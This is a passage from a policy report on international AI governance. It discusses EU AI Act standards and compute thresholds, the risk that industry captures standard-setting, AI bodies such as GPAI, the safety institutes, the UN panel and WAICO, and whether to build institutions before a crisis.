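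The dropped condition also had a flaw that any standby agreement could share. Some of the people writing the standards work for companies that would have to obey the rules, so a trigger that waits for the standards rewards delay. A final date limits how much they can gain by being slow. In the imagined AI agreement, the equivalent would be a computing limit that takes effect when the monitors pass their test, or on a fixed date with human inspectors if they haven't passed by then.

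The AI Act's duties were premature, but the result so far is postponement rather than lock-in. The delay hurts companies that prepared for 2026 and people who will be subject to high-risk systems for another 16 months without the new protections. Passing the law only after the standards existed might not have helped, because nobody would have had much reason to write the parts that only the Act required.

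Lock-in could still follow. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it receives a positive response at public consultation. Comments from the consultation then wait for the next version. This gets a usable text out sooner and plans for its correction, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep decisions easy to change. But companies will build their procedures around the first version, which will give them a reason to resist a second that differs much.

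### A computing threshold in the law

The same Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI computing. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Legislators chose computing power because developers know the figure before training ends, when nobody can yet measure a model's dangers. The threshold may become outdated faster than any standard.

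Better training methods can let capable models escape the threshold. If these methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Developers can also limit the computing used in training by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model reason for longer each time somebody uses it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who works on AI risk, argued in 2025 that longer reasoning weakens rules based on training alone. Meanwhile, larger budgets push ordinary models over the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

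The drafters expected this and let the Commission change the threshold, and add other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act. This is a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by three more. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing evidence such as its abilities and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not dangerous. Like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, a delegated act needs no national ratification, and it can introduce new kinds of measurement as well as new numbers. This would be difficult for the United States and China to copy because they would have to create a body they both trust with such decisions, as EU members already trust the Commission.

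### Who writes the standards

Anyone with power over these standards could also change them to benefit themselves, which is the risk of capture. A contributor to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, recalls suppliers trying to create monopolies by adding private extensions to shared programming languages such as Fortran and SQL.

The history of OSI has two stronger examples. In 1975 network researchers submitted a common design to the international telephone standards committee, which engineers from the telephone monopolies dominated. The committee rejected it as too risky and untested. In 1976 it published X.25, which imitated how telephone networks already worked. IBM, whose customers were tied to its equipment, also sent representatives to the OSI meetings. John Day, an American delegate, remembered that IBM's representatives exploited other delegates' quarrels and "played them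 like a violin".

Kang and Bekkers (2015), in *Just-in-time Patents and the Development of Standards*, found that companies filed weak patents just before meetings on mobile phone standards, then sent the inventors to negotiate the patented ideas into the text. Everyone who later built a compatible phone needed a licence. This finding is closer to proof of capture than a list of committee members, because it connects what the companies did to what went into the standard.

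For the AI Act, the evidence is mostly about who attends. Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC is writing the standards, and Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies and about 9% came from civil society. American technology companies were well represented.

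Those figures overstate the companies' formal power. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries vote on a draft, and that 17 partner or liaison organisations, including trade unions, consumer groups and equality bodies, can comment on it. The Commission's review is a further check. But the people who write the first draft often decide what everyone else argues about, and a trade union can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings. The 2025 shortcut makes this worse for critics with few staff, since their objections may have to wait until companies are already using the text. None of this amounts to a pattern of decisions that break the rules to favour one side, which would be the sign of capture.

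Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence and capture in the United States for their 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten named influence over academic research. The findings are expert opinion rather than measured effects, and the interviews took place before the second Trump administration and before most of the AI Act applied.

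In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl criticised the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They reported that leading developers had their own workshops with the people in charge, while most other participants had far less access. Yet Meta refused to sign the finished code, which is hard to explain if the companies had written it to suit themselves.

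That July, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. They got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems. But the standards were late, so the EU had a good reason to postpone the duties whatever the companies wanted.

### Whether waiting reduces capture

The case for waiting is that early on, only the companies understand the technology, so they write the rules, whereas universities, regulators and consumer groups will know more later. The case against is that the companies grow richer in the meantime and their private methods become what everyone uses. Standardising after the investment, which is Tanenbaum's second error, therefore lets incumbents get their methods adopted without taking part in standards meetings.

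Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) links a slowdown in the work of the internet's standards body between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial. Engineers had agreed faster when less money depended on the outcome. But IBM was already manoeuvring at OSI's first meetings, long before there was an internet industry, so starting early does not reliably prevent such conflicts.

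The telephone committee's 1975 decision shows a risk in arguing for patience. The researchers' design could fairly be called untested, but that description also served the monopolies' interests. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about capture that leads to weak regulation or none. If they are right, a captured government would find reasons to wait, and some of those reasons would be true.

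A middle course is for companies to agree on a common text first and for public bodies to revise it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggests that developers could first reach consensus through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that standards organisations could then add other parties and improve the result. This is its answer to the objection that researchers understand AI's dangerous abilities too poorly, and that those abilities change too fast, for anyone to fix a standard list of them. The approach would be quick, but the companies would choose the starting point, and their version would be hard to change after a few years of use.

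Waiting reduces capture only if somebody uses the time to train and pay independent experts. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise inside government and civil society, and funding research that doesn't come from industry. For the imagined agreement, this would mean having publicly funded engineers who could write a first log format and test it in a few data centres, with a date already set for replacing it. Those engineers would be useful even if the governments decided it was too soon to adopt any format.

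## AI bodies set up since 2020

Since 2023, several governments have founded institutes that employ engineers to test AI models. These institutes belong to a small group of AI bodies, the oldest of which dates from 2020. The group can show whether an AI body keeps its purpose while the technology and politics around it change quickly, but not what happens to an inspectorate whose tools arrive late, because none of these bodies was designed to use AI negotiators, arbitrators or monitors. Their survival so far means little, because few international organisations end within their first ten years.

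### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The G7 group of rich democracies rejected the plan in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, a Paris organisation of mostly rich countries (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). The talks led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which opened in June 2020 with 15 members, a small secretariat at the OECD and expert centres in Montreal and Paris. China never joined. GPAI's working groups wrote research reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work.

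After ChatGPT made AI a concern for heads of government, they mostly used other forums. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) lists some of them. The G7 wrote its own code of conduct for AI developers, and Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries agreed to commission a scientific report on AI.

GPAI's members spent part of 2023 negotiating a new memorandum, according to an OECD proposal (2024), and in July 2024 they merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. In *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), the OECD said the merger would reduce costs and duplication. The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and expert centres and began with 44 countries, according to the OECD's announcement (2024). It was still publishing in September 2026, when the OECD released *Agentic AI in organisations*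 (2026), a paper that lists GPAI among its subject labels and is based on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI agents.

A merger is an ordinary end for an international organisation and often means that members still want the work done. GPAI is somewhat hollow as a separate body, since it is hard to name anything it now does that the OECD would not do anyway. But it was not premature in this report's sense, because its experts could write reports without waiting for new tools. Its trouble was that governments took their urgent business elsewhere. GPAI's history also counts against the claim that early bodies crowd out later ones, since it did not stop anyone from founding newer bodies. It might have delayed the global scientific panel that Canada and France first wanted, which the UN created only in 2025, but the G7 had turned that idea down before GPAI existed.

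### Safety institutes under new names

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and committed £100 million to it over two years. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this a significant investment but less than the major AI companies spend in a week. At about the same time, the United States founded its own institute inside its standards agency. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such institutes.

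The British institute released free software for testing AI models, which researchers elsewhere also use. The British and American institutes together tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In a pilot that year, several institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open models and found that small differences in method changed the results. Governments had therefore founded the institutes before anyone had a settled way to do the measurements they were set up for. Of the existing AI bodies, the institutes come closest to pre-building. Their founders gave the staff the job of developing the missing tool, as the test-ban commission's founders did with its detectors.

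The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute, stopped covering bias and free speech, and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall mention in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

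A change of name or mission is a failure only if the original work stops. Britain's institute narrowed its mission but kept testing models for dangerous abilities, which had always been its main work. The American center changed more. It still tests models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones. A national office may properly serve its own government, so this is not capture. But no Chinese government would accept that office as a neutral judge, and a treaty could more easily use the network's methods than its staff.

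The institutes' weak point is access to companies' information. Chatham House notes that public agencies generally can't compel AI companies to reveal their training data or safety tests, and rely on what developers report or agree to show. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to offend it. No company is publicly known to have got a finding changed this way, but three years is too short a record to rule it out. Politics has been the more visible danger. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht recalls in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the American government came close to closing its institute by accident.

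### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In September 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two bodies that followed from it, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every member state.

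The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but may get it too late to act. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and the panel's founders had in effect chosen to start before the evidence was available. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners then discussed AI rules in Geneva for two days from 6 July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

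Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, writes that little of real substance has happened at the UN and that nobody there is discussing a treaty on AI (Magliveras 2026). Both may be true, but a panel set up to inform governments is better judged by whether they use its findings than by whether it regulates them. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, warns that scientific bodies "lose authority and wither" when they fail to balance independence against political support.

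The first evidence on that point will come soon. In November, New York University's Center on International Cooperation urged the Dialogue's new co-chairs to build the second meeting around the panel's work. If delegates at that meeting ignore the panel's report, it would be an early sign of hollowness, but one preliminary report and one meeting are not enough to judge by.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

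The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A month later the treaty had 38 signatories, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, 2026, for Xinhua, in Chinese).

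WAICO's tasks are mostly about development. Under Article 3 of the treaty, it will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train officials, encourage open-source projects, and align national rules and technical standards, all for civilian uses. It will not carry out inspections, although a contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog had argued for a much stronger body with authority to monitor compliance. President Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

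WAICO's members try for consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision, so no single government could paralyse WAICO as the United States did the WTO's Appellate Body. But the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras points out that a Council of three would need only two members for a quorum and could then act on a single vote, though this is true only if the other member abstains, since two thirds of two votes is more than one. Either way, a few governments could settle the rules of procedure, the budget and the scale of dues before most signatories had joined.

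The organisation may accept money from companies, individuals and other governments as well as its members, if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. A contributor to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that donors greatly influence an international organisation's mission and that proposals for AI organisations often neglect how they would be funded.

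China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify it. Because WAICO has no power to check China, it could fairly be called an instrument of Chinese policy from the start, rather than a watchdog that China might capture. Members with few other sources of AI may knowingly accept this. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Central European think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to make China's approach to AI governance seem normal to officials, who would then promote it elsewhere. Veronika Blablová is more cautious, seeing WAICO mainly as a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries, and says little is known about its funding or programme.

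AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists 10 African countries among the first signatories of the Shanghai treaty setting up WAICO. The network of institutes has one African member, Kenya, which also signed the treaty. Brazil and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO. Such overlap may become harder, because Washington was drafting a letter in August telling 35 countries that they could not be in both camps, according to Stanciuc.

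| Body | Resources | Output so far | What has changed | Risks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI (2020) | Small secretariat at the OECD, a few expert centres | Research reports | Merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | Partly hollow as a separate body; did not crowd out others |
| Safety institutes (from 2023) and network (2024) | £100 million over two years in Britain | Model tests, free software, joint exercises | New names, narrower or more national missions | Openings for capture, but none shown |
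| UN panel and Dialogue (2026) | 40 experts; one meeting a year | A preliminary report and a two-day meeting | New co-chairs for the Dialogue | Too early to tell |
| WAICO (signed in 2026) | Budget not public | A treaty; training places promised by China | From 29 signatories to 38 | Built around one member's interests; otherwise too early |

The table includes no cases of lock-in, since none of these bodies has yet made anyone buy equipment. The British testing software could eventually cause lock-in if most institutes and companies come to depend on it.

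### Do the main powers want any of this?

In a 2025 essay, Leicht predicts that institutions built before advanced AI arrives will achieve very little. He argues that the main powers have no incentive to agree, since the United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help and neither it nor China wants outsiders near its most valuable models. He adds that middle powers such as Britain and France lack the leverage to make them agree.

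Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites an American plan to sort the world into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union, yet neither opposed it as strongly as it would have if it had thought its security depended on those chips.

Perceptions of AI change faster than treaties do. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. When AI became a major political issue, ministers reopened compromises their officials had already settled, and the law almost failed.

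The record since 2020 fits the claim about incentives fairly well. None of the bodies in the table limits what anyone may build. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, concluded a binding convention on AI in September 2024, but Magliveras wrote two years later that no state had ratified it. The lack of ratifications is limited evidence for the claim, because treaties commonly take three or four years to enter into force.

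Leicht was less accurate about China. He thought a Chinese-led effort without American support was very likely to fail, because countries would fear losing access to American chips and models. So far 38 governments, including Brazil and Indonesia, have accepted that risk by signing. Signing is easy, however, and the American letter would test their willingness to ratify.

Leicht's example of the AI Act supports only part of his conclusion. The change in perceptions delayed the law and led legislators to rewrite much of it, but it passed, with duties for general-purpose models that were not in the first draft. The EU could adapt because it has a parliament, a court and majority voting among governments. Rival states negotiating a treaty share none of these, so Leicht's pessimism is more reasonable in that case.

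### What changed in 2026

Leicht also expected that wake-up calls would become less likely as officials got used to AI progress. Events in the autumn of 2026 count against that. On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026).

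Official Chinese statements on AI also changed. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that explosive growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards the same month (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026).

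The gap in awareness that Leicht described has therefore narrowed, at least at the top of the two governments that matter most. A limit that bound both countries would also meet the American condition. Leicht had argued that the United States wanted nothing from others on AI, but it might now want a matching Chinese limit.

But neither government has followed these statements with an offer to admit inspectors. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). His change in tone over ten weeks illustrates Leicht's point about shifting perceptions, and a treaty drafted in October might already no longer have matched his views.

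The tools could change the incentives. Leicht's case relies heavily on verification being intrusive, since he assumes that inspectors would need access to confidential models and training runs. He grants that researchers have made verification more feasible technically, but doubts that paranoid governments will trust it. An AI monitor that reports only whether a rule was broken would reduce the need for that access, if both sides trusted the chip it ran on. The tests that Google and outside evaluators ran without seeing each other's secrets were a first step. Whether the United States and China will have enough incentive to coordinate depends partly on how good the monitors become. This is a reason to fund the monitors early, but it doesn't by itself justify founding the organisation that would run them.

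### An agency before the crisis

Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, take nearly the opposite view. In an article published the day the Geneva Dialogue opened, they called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a body of evidence and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build up regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about the most advanced systems, but it would not license models. A coalition of willing states, perhaps including Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, could set it up so that the United States and China could not delay its start.

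Older cases support parts of this proposal. The biological weapons talks are a good reason not to wait for unanimity, and Weber's experiments favour starting with a small group and growing slowly. None of the agency's proposed tasks needs finished AI monitors, so its founders would not have to guess at a technical design.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a coalition's agency would have no right to see their models if neither government took part. Developers might give it voluntary access, as they do the institutes, and withdraw that access the first time it published something that embarrassed them. A coalition without the main powers can also do little to restrain them. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, has not stopped Russia, which never joined, from using the weapons.

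Other bodies have also already taken on much of the agency's proposed work. The UN panel gathers evidence, the institutes compare testing methods, and both GPAI and WAICO aim to help poorer countries. Chesterman and Hall say the agency would give the institutes' network a global home, but the American center has instructions to resist foreign regulation and seems unlikely to join. No international body yet provides a common system for reporting serious AI incidents or a confidential channel for warnings about new models. An office the size of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit might be able to run both.

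Their main argument is that it is "almost always cheaper" to build guardrails before a disaster than to repair the damage afterwards. They offer no figures for this. It holds for the ozone treaty but not for the seabed rules of 1982, which governments had to rewrite before anyone had mined anything.

Chesterman also argued in a paper this year on the architecture of global governance that major institutional change requires a crisis. This is compatible with creating an agency early if the agency is mainly meant to have people, contacts and plans ready when the crisis arrives. In that case, anyone proposing the agency should compare it with cheaper ways to prepare.

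### One body or several?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp wrote before GPAI opened, when a central AI organisation was only an idea, so they drew on examples from other fields. They argued that a single body has more political power, as the WTO did when negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. They also argued that it saves money for small states and campaign groups, which can't send people to every meeting.

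Central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Trade negotiators needed 8 months to agree on a 26% tariff cut among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months to agree on a 38% cut among 125 parties in the round that began in 1986. Central bodies can also break down when circumstances change because they cannot adapt. An ineffective one that survives "may become a blockade against better efforts", which is what this report calls crowding out.

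The AI bodies have been set up quickly. WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year, and the UN panel published its first report 21 months after the Global Digital Compact. This speed doesn't refute the warning about slowness, because governments committed to very little when they agreed to these bodies. Cihon and colleagues describe the same trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. An agreement that limited computing power would probably take at least as long as Kyoto did.

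The argument that a central body would be brittle has held up better. The British institute carried on when the American one's mission changed, and the UN tried again after GPAI faded. A single central AI body founded in 2020 would have exposed all of this work to the same change of government in Washington.

They were undecided about whether a single body or several would be easier to capture, and the question is still open six years later. A single body gives lobbyists one target, but having many bodies favours whoever can afford to attend them all. A ministry in a small country now has to follow AI meetings in Paris, Geneva and Shanghai as well as the summits, while Google and the American government can send staff to every one.

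The Carnegie paper predicted this outcome in 2024, a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with no one in charge, because AI raises too many separate problems for one organisation and binding treaties on many of them would be impossible for some time. It divided the work into building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits, and collective security, which includes responding to dangerous uses of AI. The UN panel now works on scientific understanding, the institutes and the OECD contribute to standards, and WAICO has claimed much of the work of sharing benefits.

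There is still no AI body dedicated to collective security. WAICO's treaty excludes all military uses, and the institutes can test models but not enforce limits on them. AI negotiators and confidential monitors would be most useful in this area, so the existing bodies don't crowd out an AI inspectorate, but they also do little to prepare for one.

The Carnegie paper also warned that rival powers might use overlapping institutions to undermine one another. The American letter about choosing camps is an early example. Reinsberg found that overlap between organisations was associated with longer survival mainly where several powerful states belonged to both. The United States and China both belong to the UN Dialogue, but none of GPAI, WAICO or the institutes' network includes both countries, so overlap is less likely to help those three survive.

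### Proposals in the drawer

Leicht expects agreements to follow a shock, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or an arms race that has become too expensive, with exhausted leaders negotiating in a hurry. He wants experts to write narrow proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". Each should use the language of its field, such as labour or security policy, and come in parts, so that leaders can adopt one useful clause at a 2 a.m. meeting without accepting the rest. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a University of Cambridge Bennett School analysis of 714 international policy documents, also favours cooperation in specific areas over agreement on broad principles.

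This is a light form of pre-building, in which someone drafts terms before the tools or the political will exist, in the hope that governments can adopt them quickly. It resembles a standby agreement without signatures or a trigger. Leicht and the supporters of early institutions therefore disagree less about whether to prepare than about what to prepare and how much of it should have offices and staff.

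Drafts tie nobody to a technology, governments can ignore them without losing anything, and they can't crowd out better drafts. The arbitration clause that WTO members took up in 2020 and the section that NOAA left empty in its mining rules both proved useful after decades in which they burdened no one. But drafts can also go out of date, perhaps faster than a signed standby agreement, because no official has a duty to update them. A 2025 proposal that covered only the training of models would already need rewriting.

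Leicht's own precedents suggest that a draft is enough when violations are hard to hide or a capable inspectorate already exists. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships after the British could no longer afford the race. It needed no inspectorate, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. His other main example of reactive diplomacy is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which he considers unusually effective while it lasted. That deal was not reached overnight, as it took some twenty months to negotiate after an interim agreement in 2013. More importantly, the negotiators could hand its verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments had founded 58 years earlier and which had trained inspectors, tested equipment and long experience in Iran.

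A crisis agreement on AI might work as a written text alone if each government can carry it out at home and others can see the result. Two countries could, for instance, agree to warn each other before releasing a model with certain abilities. But a limit on training would require each side to know what was happening inside the other's data centres, and no inspectors are ready to be sent.

Leicht's second recommendation is that governments in countries such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India learn much more about AI before a shock comes, so that they can mediate or at least follow the argument. The UN panel, founded in advance by the slow multilateral process he distrusts, is now one of the main bodies doing that work. He also recalls that leaders at Versailles in 1919 sidelined their experts and produced a treaty that helped to destabilise Germany. A good draft would have done little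 to prevent this, because leaders in a crisis mostly listen to advisers they already know, and those relationships take years of regular meetings to form.
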